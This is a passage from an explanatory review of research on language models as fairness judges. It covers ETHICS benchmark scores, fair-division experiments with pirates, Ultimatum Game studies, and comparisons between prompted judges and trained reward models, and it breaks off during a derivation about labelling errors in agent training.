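Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, tested GPT-4 on 100 groups from the hard test. When they gave it no examples and asked whether a normal American would consider each statement reasonable, GPT-4 got 70% of the groups right. They then told GPT-4 about a normal American called John, listed some of the dataset's labels as John's answers, and asked what John would say about a new statement. They picked the examples either at random or by how close they were in meaning to the new statement.

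| Examples in the prompt | Random | Chosen by similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 70% | 69% |
| 50 | 77% | 86% |

Chance moves a score on 100 groups by about 4 points, so the gain from 70% to 77% could be noise, but the gain to 86% is probably real. Rodionov and colleagues also refined their method on this dataset, which tends to make the best result slightly higher than it would be on new data.

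The 86% result used more than 50 labels, because the researchers picked a new set of 50 examples from the labelled training set for each statement. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and chose the 50 nearest matches. The 100 groups contain 400 statements, so the prompts had room for 20,000 examples in total, although many would have appeared more than once. A designer who wants to copy this method needs a large labelled pool, even though each prompt is short.

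A user who has labelled only ten cases would put all ten into the prompt, since she has no larger set to choose from. Her situation is closest to the tests with randomly chosen examples, in which three examples did no better than none. Examples could still help with everyday justice. They added little here because GPT-4 already had a good idea of what a typical American thinks. A user with unusual views might gain more from her first few labels, but this test can't show that because its labels reflect the common view.

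Rodionov and colleagues also tried to summarise John's labels in a description they could use in the prompt. They asked GPT-4 to infer his personality from his answers, and it described a logical man who values fairness, thinks people should earn recognition, and dislikes entitlement. They report that this didn't work well. Such a profile fits most people and doesn't help decide whether one bug in a hotel room entitles a guest to a new room.

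GPT-4 was marked wrong on the hotel bug example because it classified the guest's claim as unreasonable, while the claim is labelled reasonable in the dataset. Rodionov and colleagues note that the answer may depend on whether the bug is a housefly or a bed bug. GPT-4 also classified as reasonable the claim that someone deserves a day off after working a shift the day before, which is labelled unreasonable. Both of GPT-4's answers are defensible, so some disagreement remained even after the filtering.

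Doubtful labels affect scores more when a model must judge all four statements in a group correctly. With 50 examples chosen by similarity, GPT-4 got 96% of single statements right, so its error rate is close to the share of doubtful labels. Hendrycks and colleagues asked people in India to judge another part of ETHICS, on everyday right and wrong, and their answers matched 93.9% of the labels. Someone who matched the justice labels at that rate would get all four right in only about 78% of groups, fewer than GPT-4 did.

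### Could GPT-4 have seen the answers?

ETHICS had been public for about three years when Rodionov and colleagues tested GPT-4, so GPT-4's training text may have included the statements and their labels. They acknowledge this possibility but take GPT-4's nuanced explanations as evidence that it wasn't just reciting. The explanations they print are for answers that disagree with the dataset's labels, which shows at most that GPT-4 hadn't memorised those labels. The improvement from 70% to 86% is slightly better evidence, because a model that had memorised the whole test wouldn't need similar examples. Partial overlap between the training text and the test could still have raised all the scores.

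New statements reduce this problem. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) used the same method to build *JETHICS*, a Japanese dataset with about 5,300 statements each for desert and impartiality. Three or four workers checked each label, and the researchers dropped statements on which the workers were split. They gave each model eight labelled examples and tested it on 1,000 statements (250 groups of four) of each kind.

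| Model | Desert | Impartiality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.4% | 62.4% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 50.0% | 34.0% |

GPT-4o's scores are well below the 86% that GPT-4 reached in English, but the two experiments differ in language, culture, model and number of examples, so the gap can't be attributed to memorised answers. The workers agreed more about impartiality than about desert (0.78 and 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so human disagreement doesn't explain GPT-4o's weakness on impartiality. GPT-4o also did worse on impartiality than its smaller version, so a better general model isn't necessarily better at every kind of fairness judgement.

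Irrelevant wording can still change newer models' judgements. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion, such as "feeling joy" or "in my anger", to each of 1,008 desert statements from the hard test. All four statements in a group got the same emotion, so the emotion gave no reason to rank them differently. Seven models rated each statement from 1 to 7 for moral acceptability. With the emotion added, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 3% to 4% of groups. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights did so in 11% of groups with a positive emotion and 20% with a negative one.

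### Dividing treasure among four pirates

ETHICS measures how well a model's answers match common opinion, but a fairness classifier is most useful where people disagree. Han and colleagues kept the disagreement in their data, which came from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, each answered ten questions about dividing ten items among four pirates. Each person played one of the pirates and was told how many dollars each item was worth to them. Han and colleagues asked seven models the same questions in the same order, collecting 1,500 answers from each.

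Three standards from the theory of fair division are enough to follow the results. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share. It is proportional if each of the four people gets at least a quarter of the total value, as they judge it. It meets the maximin share standard if each person gets at least as much value as they could guarantee themselves by sorting the items into four piles and taking the least valuable pile.

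One of the published questions shows how the three standards differ. In it, you value the whole treasure at $241. You receive a jacket and a rum barrel, together worth $58 to you, and you value the other three shares at $17, $73 and $93.

| Standard | Value you need | Does $58 meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envy-freeness | $93.00 | No |
| Proportionality | $60.25 | No |
| Maximin share | $57.00 | Yes |

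The maximin share is below a quarter here because items such as the silver brick can't be divided. The most even way to sort the items produces piles worth $57, $58, $60 and $66. In general, envy-freeness is the strictest of the three standards. It guarantees proportionality, because if no share is worth more to you than your own, the whole treasure is worth at most four times your share, so you have at least a quarter. Proportionality in turn guarantees the maximin share, because the smallest of four piles can't be worth more than a quarter of the total.

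Some of the 150 people said whether they found their share acceptable. Others said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate, and Han and colleagues counted keeping it as judging it fair. The table shows how often people and four of the models accepted or kept each kind of share.

| The division satisfies | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6-Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
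| Envy-freeness | 81% | 82% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Proportionality | 66% | 58% | 64% | 48% | 47% |
| Maximin share, but less than a quarter for you | 46% | 42% | 19% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

People and models rank the three standards in the same order, but most of the models are much stricter. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free division and almost none that gave it only its maximin share, although nearly half of people accepted those. A classifier built on it would flag many outcomes as unfair that the people involved would have been content with. This strictness is a practical problem because an exactly fair division of indivisible items often doesn't exist. If two heirs inherit only a piano, giving it to either one leaves the other envious.

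### What 61% agreement means

The models' answers matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion weights, matched them most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra matched them 61% of the time. The models agreed with people most when the share was very small or more than half of the treasure, and people also agreed most with each other in those cases.

These figures are lower than GPT-4's 96% on single justice statements, but the highest achievable score is lower too. In a sample of 310 answers, always giving the most common human answer to each question would have matched 81% of them. However, only about four people answered each question, and if four people answered by tossing coins, their most common answer would still match 69% of their answers on average. The highest agreement a classifier could reach with new people is therefore below 81%.

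Human disagreement explains only part of the shortfall. When Han and colleagues compared the models with the most common answer to each question instead of with individuals' answers, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-70B matched about 82% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched only 68% of the time, because its stricter standard leads it to contradict majority answers as well as minority ones.

DeepSeek-70B's acceptance rates are the closest to people's, yet it matched individuals' answers less often than Phi-4 did. This can happen when people are divided. On the shares that only 46% of people accepted, a model that rejects every share agrees with 54% of people, while one that accepts 46% of them at random agrees with about 50% (0.46² + 0.54²). The first model scores higher, although the second better reflects how divided people are. A designer who needs to know whether an outcome is controversial therefore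 needs the spread of answers as well as the accuracy.

### The question helps to choose the criterion

People who saw how the whole treasure was divided said their share was acceptable in 73% of answers, but when asked about swapping, they chose to keep it in only 31%. These answers can be consistent, because someone may think their share is good enough and still trade it for a better one. Counting a swap as a verdict of "unfair" therefore mixes fairness with self-interest, and a classifier trained on swap decisions would learn both.

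Phi-4 changed in the same direction as people, from 63% to 26%. GPT-5.6-Terra barely changed, from 30% to 26%, and DeepSeek-R1 changed in the opposite direction, from 25% to 46%. Models also judged fewer shares favourably after smaller changes of wording, when Han and colleagues replaced "acceptable" with "fair" or asked about the whole allocation instead of the person's own share. The change to "fair" had less effect on the largest models.

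Han and colleagues also had a language model label the standard behind each answer from the three models that write out their reasoning. When a model was shown only its own share and asked whether it was acceptable, it usually checked whether it had a quarter of the total. When it was shown all the shares and asked whether to swap, it mostly based its answer on its own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A second labelling model chose the same standard 77.5% of the time, so these patterns are informative but individual labels are not very reliable.

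A designer who asks whether a share is acceptable has therefore already partly chosen the criterion, perhaps without meaning to. Rodionov and colleagues saw a similar effect outside justice. On short stories about everyday behaviour, GPT-4 matched 95% of labels when asked whether the author's actions were ethically acceptable, but 78% when asked whether the author did the right thing.

The story around the numbers usually mattered less. Replacing the pirates with siblings or competitors did not change the overall pattern. One exception was Phi-4, which, when it saw only its own share, accepted all proportional shares of treasure but only 27% of proportional shares of disaster supplies for refugees. Telling a model that it was generous could make it accept smaller shares and reject larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted 35% of the shares that met only the maximin standard, up from none,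 and 37% of the shares worth more than half of the treasure, down from all.

### Training on people's answers

If a model's standard is too strict, the obvious remedy is to train it on human answers. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B on 1,190 of the answers and tested them on the other 310, which came from different questions. The last column shows the result of always giving the most common human answer to each question.

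| Information and question | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Gemma before | Gemma after | Commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own share; acceptable? | 56% | 79% | 33% | 70% | 89% |
| All shares; acceptable? | 27% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 85% |
| All shares; swap? | 81% | 88% | 70% | 16% | 88% |
| All shares and others' values; acceptable? | 6% | 64% | 38% | 64% | 79% |
| All shares and others' values; swap? | 61% | 54% | 58% | 18% | 66% |
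| All questions | 46% | 73% | 56% | 50% | 81% |

Phi-4 improved from 46% to 73% overall, but most of the gain didn't require judging the share. On the two kinds of "acceptable" question with all shares visible, it mostly answered no before training and always answered yes afterwards. This raised its accuracy because people usually say yes to these questions. Gemma ended with exactly the same scores on both kinds, which suggests that it also always answered yes. Training made Gemma much worse on the swap questions.

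The low starting score also exaggerates the gain. Phi-4 scored 6% on one kind of question, where always answering no would have scored about 36%, so something besides a strict standard must have lowered its score.

The scoring barely rewards a model for doing more than copying the usual answer. When people could see all the shares but not what the others thought of them, always answering yes matched 79% of their answers, and knowing the most common answer to each question would have added only about 5 percentage points. Han and colleagues conclude that the existing human data are too small to align a model with people's judgements, but they don't claim that such training can never work. A larger dataset would help, but the scoring would also have to reward a model for recognising the cases on which people are split.

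They didn't try few-shot prompting with one person's own answers, which is closer to what Kwon and colleagues had in mind. Each person answered ten questions, so a researcher could put nine answers into a prompt and ask the model to predict the tenth. A classifier that adapts to the individual isn't bound by the ceiling for the whole group, because it can give two people different verdicts on the same share. The benefit might be small, because stable differences between people accounted for between 3% and 29% of the variation in their answers, depending on the information and the question. The rest came from the particular share or from inconsistency, and a person's earlier answers can't help predict the inconsistency.

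### People give different labels when they are teaching

Human labels also depend on what people think the labels are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people play the Responder in the Ultimatum Game, with offers from other people or from an AI. Players who were told that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than the other players did, although each rejection cost them money. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, even when the players knew they would never encounter the AI they were training.

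A designer who collects accept-or-reject decisions as labels may therefore get a stricter threshold than the same people use in ordinary play. If the agent will play for the user and should do what she would do herself, her ordinary choices are better labels. If the classifier should express what she considers fair, the choices she makes when training it may be better, because her ordinary choices also reflect how much she wants the money. The designer has to decide which behaviour to copy before measuring how accurately a model copies it, and the same is true when people reject more offers because they commit to a threshold in advance.

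Another method pays people to guess the most common opinion instead of giving their own. In the first experiment of *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 1,153 people in Britain rated how socially appropriate each of 11 ways of splitting £10 was when one player decides the split and the other has no say. They could earn an extra £0.50 if their rating of a randomly selected split matched the most common one. Because this rewards people for reporting the shared norm instead of their private view, it hides disagreement by design. It suits a classifier meant to serve a whole community, but would suit an individual user badly.

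In their second experiment, which used the Ultimatum Game, people considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model acting for someone than to reject the same offer from a person. They did not object more to a language model doing the rejecting than to a person doing it. A labelled example that gives only the amounts therefore omits who made the offer, which people care about. If a user labelled offers from people and the classifier later classifies offers from software, its threshold may be too low for her.

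### The standard a model starts with

In the LIRIS tests described earlier, models playing the Responder had different default thresholds. Other researchers have also let models play the Ultimatum Game without a criterion. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), smaller models playing the Responder accepted fair and unfair offers of $0 to $10 at the same rate, so they had no usable default. The tests in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) suggested that a model deciding on an offer might accept a large sum immediately even if the split was unfair.

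The economists Douglas Araujo and Harald Uhlig tested models with sums from $10 to $10,000. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a research brief on their work, describes three patterns of play. A model may maximise its own money. It may reject low offers, as people do in experiments. Or it may be altruistic and, as Proposer, give away well over half. The same model can switch between selfish and overly generous play depending on the situation. Models kept more for themselves when the sum was larger, and they usually offered more to a human than to another model.

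Most of these findings concern Proposers, so they don't give a threshold that a classifier would apply. But they suggest that a model's default may change with the size of the sum and who the players are. A designer who checks a classifier on $10 splits should therefore check it again on larger ones, even if the user's criterion is a simple percentage.

Instructions about character don't reliably replace the default either. Yadav and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. They expected a selfless Proposer to keep no more than 30% of the money, but the models given that role didn't consistently stay within that limit.

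The default also depends on the role the model plays. Han and colleagues placed models among the pirates, where they compared their own share with the others' and usually rejected it if they envied someone. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, studied models that divide resources among other people. When told to be fair, several tended to favour the group's total welfare over equal benefits for its members. A model asked for a "fair" verdict may therefore apply a strict standard about envy when it receives a share, and something close to total welfare when it divides resources among others.

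Cookson and colleagues found that the best way to make a model follow a specific criterion was to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", because including the word led the model to mix in other ideas it had learned about fairness. A Rawlsian user, for example, would ask for the division that gives the worst-off person as much as possible. This advice works only for users who can state their criterion. If the standard is what people in general consider fair, what the model has already learned about fairness is the main thing that makes it useful, and removing the word would discard it. The designer can then check the model's verdicts only by comparing them with people's judgements, including on cases where people disagree.

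## Comparison with supervised reward models

Someone who has labelled a few cases can train a model on them instead of putting them in a prompt. Prompting is only worthwhile if it works better than this, so Kwon and colleagues trained a supervised baseline on the same labelled examples they gave the language model. How strongly their results support prompting depends on how good that baseline was.

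### A network trained on one or ten splits

For the Ultimatum Game, the baseline was a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. The network received each split as numbers instead of a sentence. If those numbers were the two players' amounts, the network had 129 weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3.

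The network started with random weights and was trained for five passes (epochs) through the examples. With one example, its weights could be adjusted only five times. It still learned to label its training examples correctly, except under the $10 rule, where it got 90% of the ten examples right. If that rule was a plain $10 cut-off, a single threshold would have labelled all ten correctly, so the network may have needed more training.

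Kwon and colleagues point out that the numerical inputs helped the baseline, because it didn't have to extract the amounts from text. They also gave it an advantage by keeping whichever version of the network was most accurate on the 50 splits used to test it. Designers normally choose between versions using separate labelled cases, because the version that does best on a test is often partly lucky. With five versions to choose from, one after each epoch, luck alone could raise a score near 67% by up to about 8 percentage points. The real benefit was probably smaller, since each version would have differed only a little from the one before.

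The baseline was also at a serious disadvantage because it started with no information about money or people and couldn't use the explanation that came with the single example. Its design didn't include a threshold either, so training on a 40% offer labelled fair gave it no basis for classifying a 45% offer as fair too.

### What the average of 67% covers

For the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues report averages of 67% for the baseline and 91% for the language model, which they say cover the different criteria and three random seeds. They don't state whether these averages combine the ten-example and one-example runs or include the exactly-50% rule.

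The baseline's accuracy with one example depends on which runs the averages cover. If they cover only the one-example runs, it was 67%. If they weight the one-example and ten-example runs equally, and both systems scored about 91% with ten examples, it was only about 43%. Even the lower figure is possible, because a network that had seen only the $0.22 offer from the published prompt might call every offer unfair, which would be right 45% of the time on average across the 30% and 60% rules.

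### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

The baseline did much worse in DealOrNoDeal, the longer bargaining task. Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items, chosen so that neither can get more than 10 points. They take turns to propose a division, insist on one, agree, disagree or end the talks. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

In one published negotiation, Alice and Bob divide one book, one hat and three balls. The hat is worth 7 points to each of them. The book is worth 3 points to Bob and nothing to Alice, while each ball is worth 1 point to Alice and nothing to Bob. The sensible split gives Alice the balls and Bob the book, leaving only the hat to negotiate over. Whoever gets it ends up with 10 points, and the other with 3.

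Kwon and colleagues asked whether Alice had negotiated in one of four styles:

- Versatile: she never makes the same proposal more than once.
- Push-over: she gets fewer points than Bob.
- Competitive: she gets more points than Bob.
- Stubborn: she repeatedly makes the same proposal.

The labels "versatile", "stubborn", "competitive" and "push-over" are not fairness criteria. "Versatile" and "stubborn" depend on what Alice proposes, not on how the items are divided. "Competitive" and "push-over" depend on comparing the two payoffs, but a lead of one point counts the same as a lead of ten. The task therefore tests whether a prompt can convey a pattern of behaviour, and it is only indirect evidence about fairness.

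For each style, the language model and the baseline received the same three labelled negotiations, and the language model also received short explanations of the labels. The baseline was a larger network this time, with separate parts for the items and their values, the final division, and the sequence of moves. The part that processed the moves had 128 units, which takes at least 49,000 weights, and three labels are very few for so many weights. The network fitted all three examples perfectly but averaged 50% accuracy on new negotiations, compared with 90% for the language model.

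The baseline matched the language model only on the versatile style, by answering "no" 96% of the time. About 70% of the negotiations were not versatile, so answering "no" that often would score about 68%. Since the baseline scored 58% on stubborn, its average on the other two styles must have been roughly 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It probably kept giving one verdict when most of the negotiations called for the other. Kwon and colleagues measured labelling accuracy on negotiations that an agent produced during training, so the proportion of each verdict could shift as the agent changed.

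GPT-2, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, was about 15 points less accurate than GPT-3 but 24 points more accurate than the baseline. The smaller model therefore achieved more than half of GPT-3's advantage over the baseline, though this comparison can't separate the effect of earlier training on text from that of the explanations.

### Hundreds of extra labels

Kwon and colleagues kept adding labelled negotiations to the baseline's original three until it was about as accurate as the language model, which had been given three explained examples. The baseline needed hundreds more. This is the paper's best evidence that prompting saves work, since a user could explain three negotiations in a few minutes, while labelling several hundred would take hours.

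However, the estimate compares models that received different amounts of information. As described earlier, one explanation for "stubborn" nearly repeated the definition that the researchers used to mark the answers, so the language model could read in a sentence what the baseline had to work out from yes-or-no labels. Hundreds of labels may be a reasonable number to need in place of a definition, but that number doesn't measure how much the language model could infer from the negotiations alone.

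The language model may also have had easier inputs here. The negotiations printed in the paper show each side's points below the result. Kwon and colleagues don't list these points among the baseline's inputs, which included the items, their values and the final division. If the prompts included the points, the language model could judge whether Alice was competitive by comparing two numbers, while the baseline first had to learn to multiply values by quantities and add up the results.

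The researchers balanced the extra labels between "yes" and "no", a smaller detail that favoured the baseline. A user who labelled negotiations as they came might get few examples of a rare style and need more labels in total.

### Stronger rivals

In the Ultimatum Game, the obvious baseline is the midpoint learner described earlier, which fits a threshold to the labels. It averages about 95% accuracy after ten random examples and 85% to 87% after one. Against this baseline, the language model's advantage with one explained example would probably shrink to a few percentage points. The learner could also use the explanation if someone entered the $3 cut-off by hand.

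The researchers could have given the network the same cut-off by adding two labelled examples, an unfair offer of $2.99 and a fair one of $3.00. The comparison would then have shown which system made better use of nearly the same information.

A fitted threshold works well because the designer has already decided which number matters. Each negotiating style also becomes a simple threshold if the inputs are the number of repeated proposals and the difference in points, and a handful of labels might then be enough. But a designer who can choose those inputs practically knows the definition already and could write the rule without labels. Prompting is most useful when nobody can name the relevant number, and a network without pretraining is a poor alternative in those cases.

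A better comparison for a prompted language model is one that the designer fine-tunes by continuing its training on the user's labels. Both models would start with the same general information. With three or ten labels, the fine-tuned model would probably still be less accurate, because so few labels give little indication of which of its many weights should change. It might be more accurate with hundreds or thousands.

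In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on emails from one inbox, labelled by its owner. Lucca compared them with logistic regression, a standard method that gives each word or word fragment a weight and adds the weights up. Three of the questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether the message needed a reply. The table shows average accuracy on these questions. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 82.7%.

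| Labels | Logistic regression | Model with 0.8 billion weights | Model with 4 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | not applicable | 75.6% | 65.7% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 76.9% | not tested |
| 100 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| 587 | 93.1% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

Without labels, both language models did worse than always giving the same answer, even though their prompts described the options. Logistic regression did better than both at every number of labels. On the harder task of identifying the type of message, the fine-tuned models did better than logistic regression at 400 labels, but by only three to five emails out of 135.

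These results are weak evidence about other users, because they cover one inbox and 135 test emails, and the owner wrote the labels while looking at a model's suggestions. They show that a user's standard can be hard for a small prompted model to infer, and that a simple classifier can outperform such a model with about 50 labels. They also suggest that researchers should include a simple fitted classifier as a baseline, since it needs few resources and is hard to beat.

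### How present-day reward models work

Today's reward models have little in common with a network of 129 weights. A developer typically starts with a pretrained language model and adds a part that outputs a single number, the score. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and training adjusts the weights until the preferred answers tend to score higher.

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

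*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

Suppose a reward model gives an equal split a score of 2.0 and an 80–20 split a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that people prefer the equal split 82% of the time. The training loss is −ln *P*, where *P* is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose the equal split and 1.70 if they chose the other, so choices with a low predicted probability change the weights more.

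The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score of 2.0 therefore means only that people would probably prefer that split to one with a lower score, not that the split is fair. A designer who wants to classify outcomes as fair or unfair still needs some ordinary labels to find the score at which outcomes become acceptable.

Comparisons between splits might not reveal a Responder's threshold, the lowest share she accepts. If she always prefers more money, she will choose 40% over 20%, and 25% over 20%, whatever her threshold is. The designer would have to ask her to compare actions instead, such as accepting 25% and rejecting it.

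The other large difference is the amount of data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned on 150,000 examples. Human annotators ranked three answers in each example, which gives three pairs per example and about 450,000 comparisons in total. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the high cost of such data led many researchers to prompt existing language models as judges.

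### Prompted judges against trained ones

With enough data, trained reward models usually do better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares a trained model with 8 billion weights to the combined verdicts of a group of much stronger prompted models. The trained model scored higher on most tests, including one of human preferences (79.8% to 75.7%). However, the same prompted models had helped label its training data, which gave it an unusual advantage. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers judgements of websites, also notes that a reward model can be more accurate and cheaper to run if it has enough data from the task.

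A prompted model can still compete with a trained reward model using very little data. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write criteria that explained people's choices in 70 pairs of answers, then condensed these into a short list. Qwen3-8B, a prompted model with 8 billion weights, judged 80.9% of a standard set of cases correctly with the list and about 74% without it. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%.

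One data set is about 370,000 times the size of the other, so this comparison does not control for the number of labels. The test also measures general quality, which a pretrained model can already judge fairly well. The 70 pairs only had to add about 7 points to its score. They would have to add more if the criterion were specific to one unusual user.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, came closer to a matched comparison. They used pairs of answers from 17 public data sets, each pair with a reference label for the better answer. They first prompted language models to choose the better answer without showing them any labels, then used the labels to fine-tune the model. Separately, they asked the unchanged model to compare the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. They then used logistic regression to learn from the labels how much each quality should count,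 which they call reweighting.

| Method | Labels in total | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | 0 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 544 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 4,352 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighted | 4,352 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuned | about 35,000 | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
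| Reweighted | about 35,000 | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |

Compared with prompting without labels, fine-tuning on more than 4,000 labels barely helped two of the models and made the other two slightly worse. With about 35,000 labels, fine-tuning was the best method for the three Qwen models. Reweighting did better with the smaller number of labels because it had only 87 weights to learn for each data set, and the model had already compared the answers.

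The fine-tuned models in this experiment gave verdicts rather than scores, so they weren't quite reward models in the usual sense, and the prompted models had no examples to learn from. Still, the results make it doubtful that using a fine-tuned language model as the baseline would have changed Kwon and colleagues' result at three or ten labels.

Reweighting could be a practical way to build a fairness classifier. The designer could ask a language model separate questions about each outcome, such as who did more work, who needs the money more and how unequal the shares are, then learn from the user's labels how much each answer should count. With only ten labels, the list of questions would have to be very short.

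Another intermediate approach is to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), researchers trained such a classifier on 500 human labels and used it to label more data, on which they trained other models. Training directly on human labels took somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels to give better results. Performance began to rise after about 100 labels, so a user with ten would gain little from this method.

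Prompting can fail completely when a standard is personal. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a prompted judge given a description of a user correctly chose the piece of writing that best matched the user's style 49.9% of the time. A reward model trained for individual users raised the match with the user's own text by 15.5% over a random choice, and it ran about 33 times faster. The test measured the match by shared words, a narrow measure of style, and the judge had only 4 billion parameters. Still, prompting could also fail for a user with an unusual sense of fairness if the prompt contains only a general description of her.

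None of these experiments compared a prompted model with a reward model using the same few labels for a fairness criterion. For a criterion that most people share, the results suggest prompting first and training only after collecting thousands of labels. For a personal criterion, a simple fitted classifier may be better after the first 50 or 100 labels.

### A reward model for biased reasoning

A designer can also combine the two approaches by training a reward model on labels from a prompted model. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, but for a different kind of fairness. Their Fairness Reward Model scores whether each step of a language model's written reasoning relies on stereotypes about race, gender, religion or another group characteristic, not how fairly people divide money.

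Hall and colleagues started with about 4,400 questions designed to tempt a model into stereotyping. In one, a Muslim person and a Hindu person both fled the scene of a bombing, and the question is who may have just been out for a run. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Four Llama models wrote out their reasoning many times for each question, which produced 255,000 steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of these as biased and the rest as unbiased. Hall and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on the labels, which took about two hours. They trained it on single labelled steps rather than comparisons, just as Kwon and colleagues trained their baseline on single splits.

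Three members of the team each labelled 100 steps by hand to check GPT-4o-mini's labels. The model agreed with them 75% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but much of the 75% could arise by chance. Most steps are unbiased, so two labellers who each marked a random 79% of steps as unbiased would agree on about 67% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and the humans and 0.61 among the humans.

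The reward model then influences decisions by weighting votes. A language model reasons through the same case 32 times, and each answer gets a weight proportional to exp(score / *τ*), where the score is the average fairness score of its reasoning. A smaller *τ* makes differences in fairness count for more. In one case about a defendant's risk of reoffending, reasoning that treated race as neutral scored 0.931, and reasoning that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.699. With *τ* = 0.2, the first answer counts about 3.2 times as much as the second. With *τ* = 0.01, the second has practically no influence.

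Hall and colleagues tested the same trained model on three tasks that it had not seen in training:

- In predicting whether defendants would reoffend, it cut the gap in false alarms between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75%, without reducing accuracy.
- In deciding which online comments were toxic, it reduced differences related to religion and sexual orientation by up to 40%. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points.
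- In guessing people's occupations from short biographies, it narrowed the gap between men and women by more than 20%.

The reward model also worked on reasoning by Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. In the reoffending task, however, one of the two measures of racial disparity was worse than with a simple majority vote.

The researchers also prompted the same one-billion-weight Llama model to score the steps without training it on labels. It did worse than the trained version on both fairness and accuracy, so training on labels clearly helped a model this small. But those labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model. Comparing the trained model with GPT-4o-mini's own scores would have been more informative, because it would show whether the reward model was better than GPT-4o-mini or only cheaper to run.

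The reward model seems to have learned some of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini tended to flag any mention of a link between a group and crime, even when the reasoning didn't go on to use it. In one case, the reward model gave 0.744 to reasoning that mentioned such a link but based the decision on other facts, and 0.745 to reasoning that used the defendant's race in its conclusion.

To build a classifier for divisions of money, a user might put ten labelled splits into a prompt, have the language model label 100,000 more, and train a small reward model on the result. If the language model's mistakes were random, many of them would cancel out in training. If it consistently used a 40% threshold when the user meant 30%, the reward model would learn the 40% threshold precisely.

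## Using the model's verdicts to train an agent

Kwon and colleagues wanted labels to train agents, so they report both labelling accuracy and agent accuracy, the share of a trained agent's choices that match the criterion. The two can differ a lot because some labelling errors disappear during training while others get worse.

### The training loop

In the Ultimatum Game, each step of training begins with a proposed split, which the agent accepts or rejects as the Responder. A program describes the split and the action in words, the language model outputs yes or no, and the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent's weights then change slightly before the next split.

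Kwon and colleagues' agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts the reward for each action. Here it takes a split and outputs one number for accepting and one for rejecting. The agent usually takes the action with the higher number, but sometimes picks at random to learn about the other. After a reward *r*, training adjusts the prediction *Q* for the chosen action to reduce (*r* − *Q*)². The prediction that minimises this loss is the average reward, so the network gradually learns each action's average reward for a given kind of split.

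The agent trained for 10,000 steps with rewards taken from the 50 saved verdicts, so each split would have come up about 200 times if training used all the splits equally.

### Random errors and fixed errors

Suppose the language model gives a wrong verdict with probability *e*, independently each time. The right action then earns 1 − *e* on average and the wrong action earns *e*, a difference of

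(1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*

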